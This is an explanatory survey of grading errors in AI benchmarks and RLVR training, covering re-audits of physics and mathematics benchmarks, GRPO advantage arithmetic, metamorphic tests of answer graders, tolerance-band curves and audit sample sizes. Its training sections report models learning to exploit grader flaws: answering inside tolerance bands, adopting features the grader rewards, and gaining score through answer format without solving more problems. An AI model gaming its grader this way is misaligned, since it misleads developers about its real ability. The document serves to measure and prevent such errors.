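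Ansari and colleagues then removed the questions with benchmark errors from the first four benchmarks. In CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they repaired 48 of the 51 defective questions and removed the other three. They ran the models again on the resulting question sets and marked the answers for all six benchmarks with a model judge adapted from the one for Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Sol.

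| Benchmark | Questions | mean@4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 34.0% → 95.4% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 24.0% → 95.9% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 85.0% → 93.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 55.9% → 91.4% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 72.0% → 98.0% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | unknown → 94.4% |

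(The original CritPt score is a mean@5 from Artificial Analysis.)

The 94.4% for CritPt means that the model solved 51 of the 54 problems at least once in four attempts. There is no earlier score on this measure. The original 32.3% corresponds to the 87.5% figure, so comparing it with 94.4% would exaggerate the change. On HLE-Physics the two measures differ by almost 13 points, so the model was still unreliable on many questions that it could solve.

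The causes of these increases differ a good deal from one benchmark to another. On PHYBench, the original grader accepted an average of 26.5 answers per attempt. In the new runs the model averaged 78.5 correct answers on the 87 retained questions. If it did equally well in both sets of runs, the original grader accepted at most about a third of its correct answers, which makes β at least 66%. The same calculation gives 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. (These figures count an answer as accepted only if it got full marks. PHYBench's partial credit would make the original scores look less bad.)

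Here β did differ between models, and the ranking changed. Gemini originally led GPT-5.6-Sol by 20 points, 46.5% to 26.5%, but almost all of that lead came from grading errors. After re-marking, Gemini scored 89.9%, GPT-5.6-Sol 90.2% and Fable 5 87.6%. With only 87 questions, differences this small are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Extra attempts did little to offset grading errors, because a script that can't recognise a formula will usually reject it again when the model repeats it. If the PHYBench grader had rejected correct answers at random, GPT-5.6-Sol would have had at least one of four attempts accepted on about 67 (77%) of the retained questions. It did so on only 34 of the original 100.

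The same calculation gives an even higher β for PRISM-Physics, between 81% and 88% for the three models. These rates exceed those that Huang and colleagues found for scripts on general science. The audit run suggests a lower β of 65%, since the grader accepted 26 answers to the 74 sound questions and wrongly rejected the other 48. Oddly, the grader accepted twice as many answers from the single attempt in that run as it did on average in the scoring runs (26 against 13). The two sets of runs had different response budgets, and a grader this strict may be sensitive to small differences in how a model presents its answers.

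### Removing questions or correcting marks

The HLE-Physics result has a different cause. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose by 31 percentage points only because the audit removed questions. The model averaged 95.5 accepted answers out of 202 before the audit and 91.2 out of 116 afterwards.

That does not make the increase spurious, since a question with no correct reference answer can't measure anything. But the auditors looked for defective questions only where GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so any that it had passed stayed in the test. Suppose a tenth of the 104 questions it passed were also defective, and it passed them on every attempt. Removing those as well would lower its score from 78.7% to about 77%. If half were defective, the score would fall to 61%. The audit gives no way to tell which case is closer to the truth.

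The selection may also favour GPT-5.6-Sol. Three models were nearly tied on the original HLE-Physics, with GPT-5.6-Sol at 47.3% and both Fable 5 and Kimi K3 (an open model) at 47.0%. On the retained questions they scored 78.7%, 75.7% and 72.8% respectively. Removing questions that one model had failed would give that model a lead like this even if all three were equally good. The lead could also be due to chance, since there are only 116 questions.

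Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after removing questions come from different sets of questions. They reply that the model often solved a removed question correctly even though the reference answer was wrong, so the removed questions are not simply the ones it can't do. This defence is reasonable, but it would be stronger if they reported the model's score on the removed questions with corrected reference answers.

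CMT-Benchmark offers a better test, because nearly all the questions were kept and the same judge marked the answers before and after the repairs. The average number of accepted answers rose from 30.5 to 42.7. But repairs can also make a question easier. In one question, the AI model had to pick the true statements from four about a quantum Ising model, which is a row of interacting spins in a magnetic field. The original reference was (a) and (c), and the AI model chose (a) and (b). Statement (c) was that the correlation between two spins decays exponentially with distance. This is false as written, because a field along the spins' axis gives each spin a non-zero average, so the correlation levels off at the product of the averages. The repaired version subtracts that product, which makes (c) true, and the AI model then chose (a), (b) and (c), matching the new reference.

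Ansari and colleagues say their repairs do not simplify the intended physics. But a solver who overlooked the levelling-off would get the repaired statement (c) right, after getting the original wrong.

### The CritPt gap

GPT-5.6-Sol reached a mean@4 of 82.6% on the 56 audited CritPt problems with their original wording. Repairing 19 of them and removing two raised this to 87.5%. Artificial Analysis reports 32.3% for all 70 problems, which is 50 points below the score before the repairs. The 14 unaudited problems can't explain the whole gap, because a model that failed all of them would still have scored 66% overall.

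Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, which include more than the grader. Artificial Analysis ran the original problems without an agent scaffold, whereas GPT-5.6-Sol had tools in the new test. Tools don't explain the whole gap, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% without them.

The standard of marking also changed. CritPt's own script requires a completed code template and, for exact results, 12 significant digits. A model judge may pass an answer that is slightly imprecise or that the tested model would have miscopied into the template. CritPt's reference answers are private, so one reviewer per problem worked out a new answer and could use AI tools to help. If a reviewer's AI tool made the same mistake as the tested model, the wrong answer would count as correct.

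Anthropic got a similar result from a separate correction. According to Ansari and colleagues, it obtained expert corrections to 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts. The model, judge and question set differed from those behind the 87.5% figure, so the two scores are close partly by luck. But two teams have now found that a current model can solve most of these problems when the wording is clear and the marking is less rigid.

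### The bias of a one-sided audit

An audit that checks only rejected answers can restore marks but never take them away. If it finds every false rejection, it adds aβ to the observed score, and the result is

$$p + a\beta = a + (1-a)\,\alpha$$

When only rejected answers are rechecked, the corrected score is still too high by (1 − a)α, where a is the model's true accuracy and α is the fraction of wrong answers the grader accepts. For a model at 95% with α at 1%, the error is a negligible 0.05 points. For a model at 20% with α at 5%, it is 4 points. Checking only rejections is therefore a sensible way to save work when grading strong models on questions that are hard to guess, but a poor way to compare strong models with weak ones.

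It also misses answers that match a faulty reference, and the UGPhysics scores show that there were some. Gemini's original score of 86.5% means an average of 86.5 accepted answers per attempt, but only 82 questions passed the audit. On average, at least 4.5 of the accepted answers must therefore have been to the 18 questions that reviewers rejected as defective. A model that repeated the textbook rule about damping would have received a mark for a wrong answer. Some of the other accepted answers may have been reasonable responses to ambiguous questions.

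Ansari and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by marking new responses to every retained question, so an answer no longer passed just because the old script had accepted it. In the four benchmarks with one-sided audits, however, the judge still compared most responses with reference answers that no auditor had checked. Full reviews, like those of CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, address the problem properly. Those two reviews found defects in 51 of 106 questions, which is a reason to be wary of the unchecked questions in the other benchmarks.

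### TheoPhysEval: disputes over the answer key

Chandra and colleagues released TheoPhysEval in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it with web search and 92% without, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92% in both conditions. Each agent had only one run, and with 49 out of 50 correct, the usual 95% interval for the true rate extends down to about 89%.

Astra's 98% was calculated after the experts had corrected several of their own solutions, each time to an answer that agreed with Astra's. The paper does not state how many they corrected. If it was three, the original answer key would have given Astra 92%, since each problem is worth two percentage points.

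Two other problems did not fully specify a convention, so Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to allow the conventions the agents had used. That was fair to the five agents they tested, but a later model that used a different, equally valid convention could still lose the mark.

The one remaining failure may also be partly due to the question, which shows a curve and asks for a simple differential equation that produces it. No agent solved it, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves "some play on the terms" of the question. They kept the question because researchers often have to work from slightly imprecise data.

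This way of settling disputes is also one-sided, because a failure by the best agent prompted the second look. The risk is smaller than in most benchmarks because a wrong method is unlikely to reproduce an unguessable wrong number. But some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so an expert and an agent could still share an error.

### FrontierMath, version 2

Epoch AI's first corrections to FrontierMath were small. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch AI found faults affecting two of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier. It fixed a grader error in one problem and re-marked old responses, which gave the point to GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. The other problem had an error in its statement. Epoch AI corrected it and retested only models that had scored above 10%, and GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2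 solved it. Each problem is worth about two points, so GPT-5.2 Pro stood to gain about four, while the weakest models gained nothing.

A public sample problem was also misstated. Several models had been answering 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed. Epoch AI fixed the wording but did not change the old scores, because the public set is only for illustration.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. The final figure, published with version 2 in June, was 42%. In Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 of the 300 problems and removed five (43% in total), and in Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the 50 and removed seven (38%). The errors were therefore not confined to the most difficult problems.

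Epoch AI's posts, as quoted in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, describe higher scores on version 2 with broadly similar rankings. The formula gives this result when β is large but about the same for every model, as would happen if the errors were mostly in the problems and their reference answers.

The highest possible score on the old Tier 4 may have been well below 100%. If no model could have earned the mark on any of the 19 faulty problems, a perfect model would have scored 62%. The true maximum was probably higher, because some corrections may only have clarified the wording. On the revised tier, OpenAI reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.

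## What happens when a model is trained against its grader?

Grading errors can change the model as well as its score, because developers use the same kinds of grader in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to each problem and a grader marks each one 1 or 0. Training then makes the responses marked above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, pushes each response up or down according to its advantage,

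$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where r_i is the response's mark, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's marks. If all the marks are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The table shows what one grading error does to a group of four.

| The four answers | Marks | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One right, three wrong, no grading error | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
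| The same, with one false acceptance | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| The same, with the right answer rejected | 0, 0, 0, 0 | all zero |
| Four right, with one false rejection | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

The false acceptance reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as the right one. When the grader rejects the only right answer, the model learns nothing from the problem. In the last row, the model has nothing left to learn about the problem, but training still discourages it from writing the answer in the form the grader rejected.

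Early in training, a script that rejects right answers often leaves the model with nothing to learn from a problem. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard mathematics problems, with eight responses to each. At one early stage, their script marked all eight responses wrong on 50% of the problems. When two language models checked the rejected responses, that figure fell to 35%. About one problem in seven therefore gave the model no training signal only because the script had missed a right answer.

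### Random errors

Suppose the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. With α again the share of wrong answers that it accepts and β the share of right answers that it rejects, a right answer gets an average mark of 1 − β and a wrong one gets α. The difference, which is what the model learns from, is

$$(1-\beta) - \alpha = 1 - \alpha - \beta$$

A perfect grader gives a difference of 1. If α is 1% and β is 15%, the difference is 0.84, so the learning signal shrinks by 16%. For the model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, the difference would be 0.50.

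Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified version of this kind of training. In their analysis, if the factor is positive, the model improves more slowly but eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect grader. At zero it stops improving, and below zero it gets worse. In their experiments on Python programming, the switch from improving to getting worse came at zero, as predicted. But real training runs end before the model catches up. Gupta and Joshi found that with a factor of 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0 when most of the grader's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

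Dividing by the standard deviation makes the loss of signal depend on how often the model is right. With the same α of 1% and β of 15%, Rad and colleagues' formula gives a signal of about 85% of normal for a model that is right half the time, but only 46% for one that is right 95% of the time. The stronger model makes so few mistakes that false rejections outnumber them by nearly three to one and obscure the real differences within each group.

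The analysis also assumes that the grader errs independently on each response. But a script that can't parse a particular reference answer may reject every right response to that problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), cited by Gupta and Joshi, reports a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures within groups of eight responses, though some of that may simply reflect how hard each problem was.

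### Errors that a model can learn to produce

Many grading errors depend on features of the response, such as its notation or how close a number is to the reference answer. A model can learn to produce or avoid these features, so the grader's error rate can change during training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark these perfectly, so they could add chosen errors to the marking and still measure true accuracy. The table shows how often two of their models were right on 500 new problems after training with different graders.

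| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts anything within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a harmless feature | 64.3% | 54.3% |
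| Accepts any response with a harmful feature | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The tolerance band did far more damage than accepting half of all wrong answers at random. Within about 50 training steps, the models learned to give answers inside the band almost every time. Nearly every response then got the same mark, and learning stalled. Keeping only the half of the band above or below the right answer made the results worse, even though the grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. This is probably because the one-sided band trained the models to overestimate or underestimate.

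These sums have exact answers, so every other answer inside the band was wrong. In a physics problem, most answers within 1% of the reference may be right apart from rounding, so the harm should be smaller. But a band can also reward a wrong method. If a 5% band accepts answers from the small-angle formula for a pendulum, training doesn't push the model to learn the correction.

In the last two rows of the table, the grader accepted any response with a certain feature, whether or not the answer was right. The effect of training depended on what usually accompanied that feature. The harmless feature usually came with sound working, so the models kept most of their arithmetic ability. The harmful one came with a habit that produced wrong answers, and training reinforced that habit too. In further runs, Egashira and colleagues found that features that were rare at the start and associated with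 wrong answers tended to disappear.

False rejections mostly delayed learning, because a model can find another way to write a correct answer. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every response in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. OLMo did worse when the grader rejected half of its correct answers at random, because random rejections gave it no feature to avoid.

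Using an exact grader at every tenth step undid most of the stalling, but preventing the collapse in the last row required using one at every second step.

### When is an imperfect grader good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and, with a set probability, reversed every test result for a group of responses. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one point of the 89.0 reached without errors. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. The one-point figure is uncertain, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

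Reversing the grades for a whole group of responses is a mild error. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, but if this happens to a random fifth of the groups, the other four fifths outweigh them. Reversing the grades for individual responses mixes up right and wrong answers within a group, and reversing only 10% of them lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4.

Plesner and colleagues got mixed results with real graders. When a 30-billion-parameter model judge replaced the tests, the best score was 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4 and then declined, while the marks the judge gave kept rising. On multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, training with 30% of groups reversed gave 60.3% and training without errors gave 60.0%. All four results come from single runs.

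Gupta and Joshi compare this study with Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), whose title seems to contradict it. They attribute the apparent conflict to the different errors in the two studies. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the errors tended to cancel. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model tended to give, so the same mistake earned a mark every time. The average drop on five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the references wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

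The survey concludes more broadly that the kind of grading error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning. False acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stall or reverse it. Errors tied to particular problems usually do limited damage, because a model can't exploit them on other problems. For example, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests always accepted certain wrong programs. The survey reports that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20.

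This explains most of the disagreement, but not all of it. When Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the marks on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without marking errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the formula for random errors predicts only slower learning at that rate. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

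If the kind of error matters more than the rate, a grader's accuracy before training is a limited guide to how well it will work for training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges on medical, legal and financial tasks. Very inaccurate judges could harm training, but among the rest, the judge that agreed best with a stronger reference model often did not produce the best trained model. The training reward is no better a guide, because it rises whether the model is learning the subject or the grader's mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect false acceptances, so someone has to check a sample of answers separately.

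### What repairing false rejections gained

Xu and colleagues trained two models, each once with only a script as the grader and once with a small model, TinyV, rechecking the answers the script rejected. They chose problems that the script had trouble grading. Rechecking added 6% to the training time.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, script → with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, script → with TinyV |
|---|---|---|
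| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% → 68.7% | 62.7% → 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% → 73.4% | 79.8% → 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% → 43.4% | 48.2% → 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% → 32.4% | 38.0% → 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% → 54.5% | 57.2% → 60.0% |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for a script to mark. Without it, the gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The 1.6-point gain comes largely from AMC, where the rise from 48.2% to 53.0% is equivalent to four more correct answers out of 83.

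The tests also had different graders, with a language model marking HardVerify-Math and the original script marking the other three. The large gain therefore came on the test whose grader most resembled TinyV, which was trained on language models' verdicts. The scores alone don't show whether the models became better at problems with complicated answers or at writing such answers in a form that a language model accepts.

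### Higher scores without more problems solved

Training on a grader's conventions can raise a model's score by lowering β, the share of correct answers that the grader rejects. Suppose β is 15% and α, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, is 1%. A model that is right 90% of the time then scores 76.6%. If training teaches it to write answers that the grader can read, and β falls to 5%, it scores 85.6% even though it solves no more problems than before.

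There is direct evidence that this happens, though it comes from fairly small models and concerns where they put the answer. None of it measures the effect on a leading model's score on a physics benchmark.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained models to put the final answer after a fixed marker. They tested the models on 1,319 school mathematics problems, using a strict grader that required the marker and a lenient one that took the last number in the response if the marker was missing. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 77.7% to 91.6% under the strict grader but fell by 0.2 points under the lenient one. Its score did not change under Math-Verify, which reads the whole response. The score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 11.1% to 75.4% under the strict grader but by only 4.6 points under the lenient one.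 People also checked answers in three of the experiments, and each time the gain under the strict grader was larger than the real gain.

The effect can look like a new ability in another subject. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested four pairs of publicly released 7-billion-parameter models, each a model before and after training on mathematics, on multiple-choice questions from other fields. With answer-extraction programs from public code, the average gain was 22.5 points. Most of these programs looked first for a letter in a box, where the trained models had learned to put it. The untrained models more often wrote something like "The correct answer is B". With a program that recognised both forms, the gain was only 4.0 points.

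The result depends on the models and the extraction program. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained by another method, almost all the reported gain was real, because the untrained version already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu also produced new responses with new prompts, so the figures do not show how much of any published gain was due to format.

Longer training can add real ability. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that brief training on mathematics mainly taught a small model to use the required answer format. After 2,000 further steps, its accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%.

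A model that has learned one answer format can also lose marks under a different grader. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B five times to put its answers in a box, then asked for the fixed marker instead. The original model had used the marker 95% of the time when asked. In four of the five runs, the trained model used it 35 to 74 percentage points less often, and nearly always gave a boxed answer instead. A grader that accepted only the marker would have rejected those answers even when they were right.

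## How can a grader be tested before its scores are used?

Before using a grader to score or train a model, developers can find many of its errors by giving it rewritten reference answers. If the stored answer is 1/2, the grader should also accept 0.5, 2/4, and 1/2 followed by a full stop. These are all equivalent, so any rejection is an error, and no expert is needed to confirm it. The reverse test changes the answer's meaning, for example by adding one, so any acceptance is an error. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The first test works only if the rewritten answer is still correct, and 2/4 would not be if the question asked for a fraction in lowest terms.

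### An audit of four graders

In September 2026 Xin published a test of this kind on four widely used mathematics graders. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts. The table shows how often each grader accepted an answer that meant the same as the reference.

| Grader | Accepted, forms it claims to handle | Accepted, all forms | Crashed or timed out |
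|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87% | 0% |
| Cascade: text, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | 87% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% | 0% |

The published figures range from 53.8% to 95.2%, but they cover different answers for different graders. Xin scored each grader only on the answer forms it is meant to handle, which for the text normaliser excludes sets and unreduced fractions. The middle column adds the remaining forms, using rejection rates that Xin reports separately, and there the text normaliser and the cascade are level.

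Math-Verify's two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. A large gap is unsurprising, because many of the rewrites were in LaTeX, which the plain-expression setting does not fully support. Still, readers cannot tell how answers were marked if a benchmark report names only the library and not the setting.

Changes to whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. It accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop or a line break. Xin concludes that the main weakness is in tidying text, not in parsing mathematics. The mix of rewrites exaggerates the share of failures due to whitespace and punctuation, because half of the equivalent rewrites changed only those. The grader rejected 37.2% of these rewrites and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but the test included about 25 times as many whitespace and punctuation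 rewrites.

The audit also separates crashes from rejections. All the cascade's failures on equivalent answers were crashes. The counts imply that the text normaliser rejected nearly all the answers on which the cascade crashed. Either fault denies a correct response its mark, but a program can log a crash and pass the answer to another grader, whereas a false rejection looks the same as a correct one.

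Crashes can also make a grader look strict. A program that crashed on every wrong answer would have no false acceptances, so Xin gives no error rate when a grader returned no verdicts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, reports that a checker for structured data accepted none of 80 wrong inputs, but only because it could not read any of them.

Xin tested graders by adding one to the reference answers. Only the cascade accepted any of the altered answers, because its relative tolerance is too wide to catch a difference of one in large whole numbers.

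Ray also tested a deliberately faulty arithmetic grader that took the first number in a response as the answer. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced that to 28, and adding a tighter tolerance reduced it to zero. But a stricter grader can also fail to read more responses. In a comparison on 100 other responses, a stricter grader accepted none of the 60 wrong ones but could read only 76 of the 100. Math-Verify accepted 10 of the wrong ones and could read 90 of the 100.

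These rates don't show how many marks a model would lose, because the rewrites are not a sample of what models write. For example, a model that puts its answer in a box usually leaves the full stop outside it, and models also use forms that no list of rewrites includes. The test finds faults with little effort, but measuring how often they affect marks requires real responses.

### Ten answers to one physics problem

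A tolerance band needs a further test, because it should accept some numbers that differ from the reference. Suppose a question asks for the total mechanical energy of a 1,000 kg satellite in a circular orbit 400 km above the Earth, with potential energy zero at infinity. With M and R for the Earth's mass and radius, and h for the altitude,

$$E = -\frac{GMm}{2(R+h)}$$

Taking GM as 3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s² and R as 6,371 km gives −2.943 × 10¹⁰ J. Before running the grader, the tester writes down what it should do with each of these answers.

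| Answer | Where it comes from | Difference | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.943 × 10¹⁰ J | Reference answer | None | Accept |
| −2.94 × 10¹⁰ J | Rounded to three figures | 0.1% | Accept |
| −2.955 × 10¹⁰ J | Earth's mass taken as 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 0.4% | Accept |
| −2.928 × 10¹⁰ J | Earth's radius taken as 6,400 km, with rounded G and M | 0.5% | Accept |
| −29.43 GJ | Different unit, same energy | None | Accept |
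| −3.128 × 10¹⁰ J | Altitude left out | 6.3% | Reject |
| −5.887 × 10¹⁰ J | Kinetic energy left out | 100% | Reject |
| −4.98 × 10¹¹ J | Altitude used as the orbital radius | Factor of 17 | Reject |
| +2.943 × 10¹⁰ J | Wrong sign | Sign | Reject |
| −2.943 × 10¹⁰ kJ | Wrong unit | Factor of 1,000 | Reject |

Any band from about 0.6% to 6% sorts all ten correctly, provided the grader handles signs and units. A 10% band would accept the answer that leaves out the altitude. If the altitude were 300 km, that mistake would change the answer by only 4.7%, so even a 5% band would accept it. A benchmark that generates new numbers for each question therefore has to repeat the test.

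Some graders ignore signs. In *QCBench*, a set of 350 chemistry calculations, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a free energy question whose reference answer is 34.2. Their model judge accepted −34.2, and they defend this as a chemically meaningful equivalence. Reversing a reaction reverses the sign, but −34.2 is acceptable only if the question left the direction open.

Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, ran similar tests on a grader for medical physics calculations such as radiation doses. The grader accepted all 9,000 answers whose error was 0.9 times the permitted limit and rejected all 9,000 whose error was 1.1 times the limit. It also accepted all 7,334 answers given in an equivalent unit and rejected all 8,234 given in an incompatible one. Nusrat also looked for the single fixed answer that would pass most often. That answer passed on at most 8% of the items in every category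 but one, where it passed on 29% because the true values vary so little.

Nusrat also listed 97 wrong methods before running any model and calculated the answers they would give. Applying each method at every relevant difficulty level produced 180 test cases. In 146 cases, the typical error was at least twice the tolerance band, and the grader rejected the answer in 71% to 100% of trials. In 26 cases, the typical error was smaller than the band, and the grader rejected the answer in at most 48% of trials. It never detected answers that omitted either of two corrections required to calibrate a radiation beam.

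These tests did not catch faults in the questions. Nusrat read all nine rejected answers from the four best models and found model errors in five. The other four followed a standard report on radiation shielding where the questions departed from it or left a factor unstated. A second program had reproduced the reference answers to about one part in 10¹⁵, but both programs followed the same specification, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in it.

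Checking real answers near the edge of the band also helps. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), which tests simulation code, inspected the passing submissions with the largest errors and the failing ones with the smallest. Errors in correct submissions reached no more than about 0.6 of the tolerance. In the satellite problem, a 1% band would leave a similar margin.

A tolerance band should be tested on problems that were not used to choose it. In *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), the best fixed tolerances caught 52 of 53 planted errors in numerical code without a false alarm. But the researchers had chosen those tolerances with access to every planted error and every correct run, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would work on new cases.

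### The score as a function of band width

Once a model has answered the questions, a program can mark the same answers again with different bands. For n answers x₁ to xₙ and reference answers r₁ to rₙ, the score at a relative tolerance δ is

$$S(\delta) = \frac{\text{number of answers with } |x_i-r_i| \le \delta\,|r_i|}{n}$$

This curve never falls as δ increases. A steep slope means that many answers lie close to the edge of the band, so a small change in width would change the score a lot. Ideally the curve rises quickly as the band widens to include rounding differences, then stays flat until the band is wide enough to accept an answer from a wrong method. In the satellite problem the curve is flat from 0.5% to 6.3%, so δ should be set in that range.

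*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) reports such a curve for an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5. The questions are about US Treasury documents, not physics, but the table shows how to read such a curve. "Skills" are reusable instructions that the agent wrote after analysing its own failures.

| Relative tolerance | 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without skills | 60.6% | 66.3% | 72.8% | 77.2% | 79.7% |
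| With skills | 68.1% | 70.8% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 82.4% |

Without skills, the agent's score rises by 6.5 points as the tolerance widens from 0.1% to 1%, and by another 6.9 from 1% to 10%, so it does not level off in that range. Lucky guesses explain little of this rise. If the answers still wrong at 1% were scattered evenly over one power of ten on a logarithmic scale, widening the band to 10% would add only about two points. Alzubi and colleagues saw the agent read neighbouring table cells by mistake, which could produce wrong answers close in size to the correct ones. Other answers may be correct but rounded differently, and only reading them would show how many.

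The width of the tolerance band also affects the comparison between the two versions of the agent. Skills add 7.5 points with no tolerance but only 2.7 points with a 10% tolerance.

Xie and colleagues widened the tolerance band used to grade 24 models. Scores were steady at strict tolerances but then rose sharply, with Grok-3 going from about 38% to 68%, though the ranking mostly stayed the same. By contrast, *GaussianBench* (2026), which checks the physics of simulated scenes, reports that doubling every permitted error changed no verdicts across 47 scenes.

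If different problems have different bands, the evaluator can multiply all of them by the same factor and plot the score against that factor.

### How many answers should people check?

An audit needs random samples of both accepted and rejected answers. Suppose a share w of the accepted answers is really wrong. The chance that an auditor finds no errors among n of them is (1 − w)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives

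$$w \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 accepted answers contain no errors, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the answers the grader accepts are wrong. With 100 answers the limit is 3%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. One error among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on medical harms, gives the same rule and warns that finding no events does not prove there are none. The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error. An auditor who misses one in five can only put the limit at 1.25%. The answers should also come from different problems, since one wrong reference answer can affect every attempt at the same question.

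This limit applies to the share of accepted answers that are wrong, not to α, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Suppose the grader accepts 90 of a model's 100 answers, and 1% of those 90 are wrong. If all ten rejections are right, the model gave 10.9 wrong answers on average and the grader accepted 0.9 of them, so α is about 8%. These false acceptances add only 0.9 points to this model's score, but the same α could add much more to a weaker model's. To show that α is below about 1%, people would have to identify 300 wrong answers and confirm that the grader rejected them all.

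Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to divide the work when the aim is to correct a score for both kinds of error. Let p be the observed score on n responses and a the corrected accuracy, with β again the share of correct answers that the grader rejects. If people have labelled m₀ wrong answers and m₁ correct ones to measure the grader, the variance of a is approximately

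$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-a)^2\,\dfrac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m_0} + a^2\,\dfrac{\beta(1-\beta)}{m_1}}{(1-\alpha-\beta)^2}$$

For a model that is right 95% of the time, with α at 1% and β at 15%, nearly all the uncertainty from labelling comes from the estimate of β. This leaves the corrected score uncertain by about ±8 points if 100 correct answers are labelled, and by about ±2.5 points if 1,000 are. For a model that is right 20% of the time, with α at 5%, labelling wrong answers helps more than labelling correct ones.

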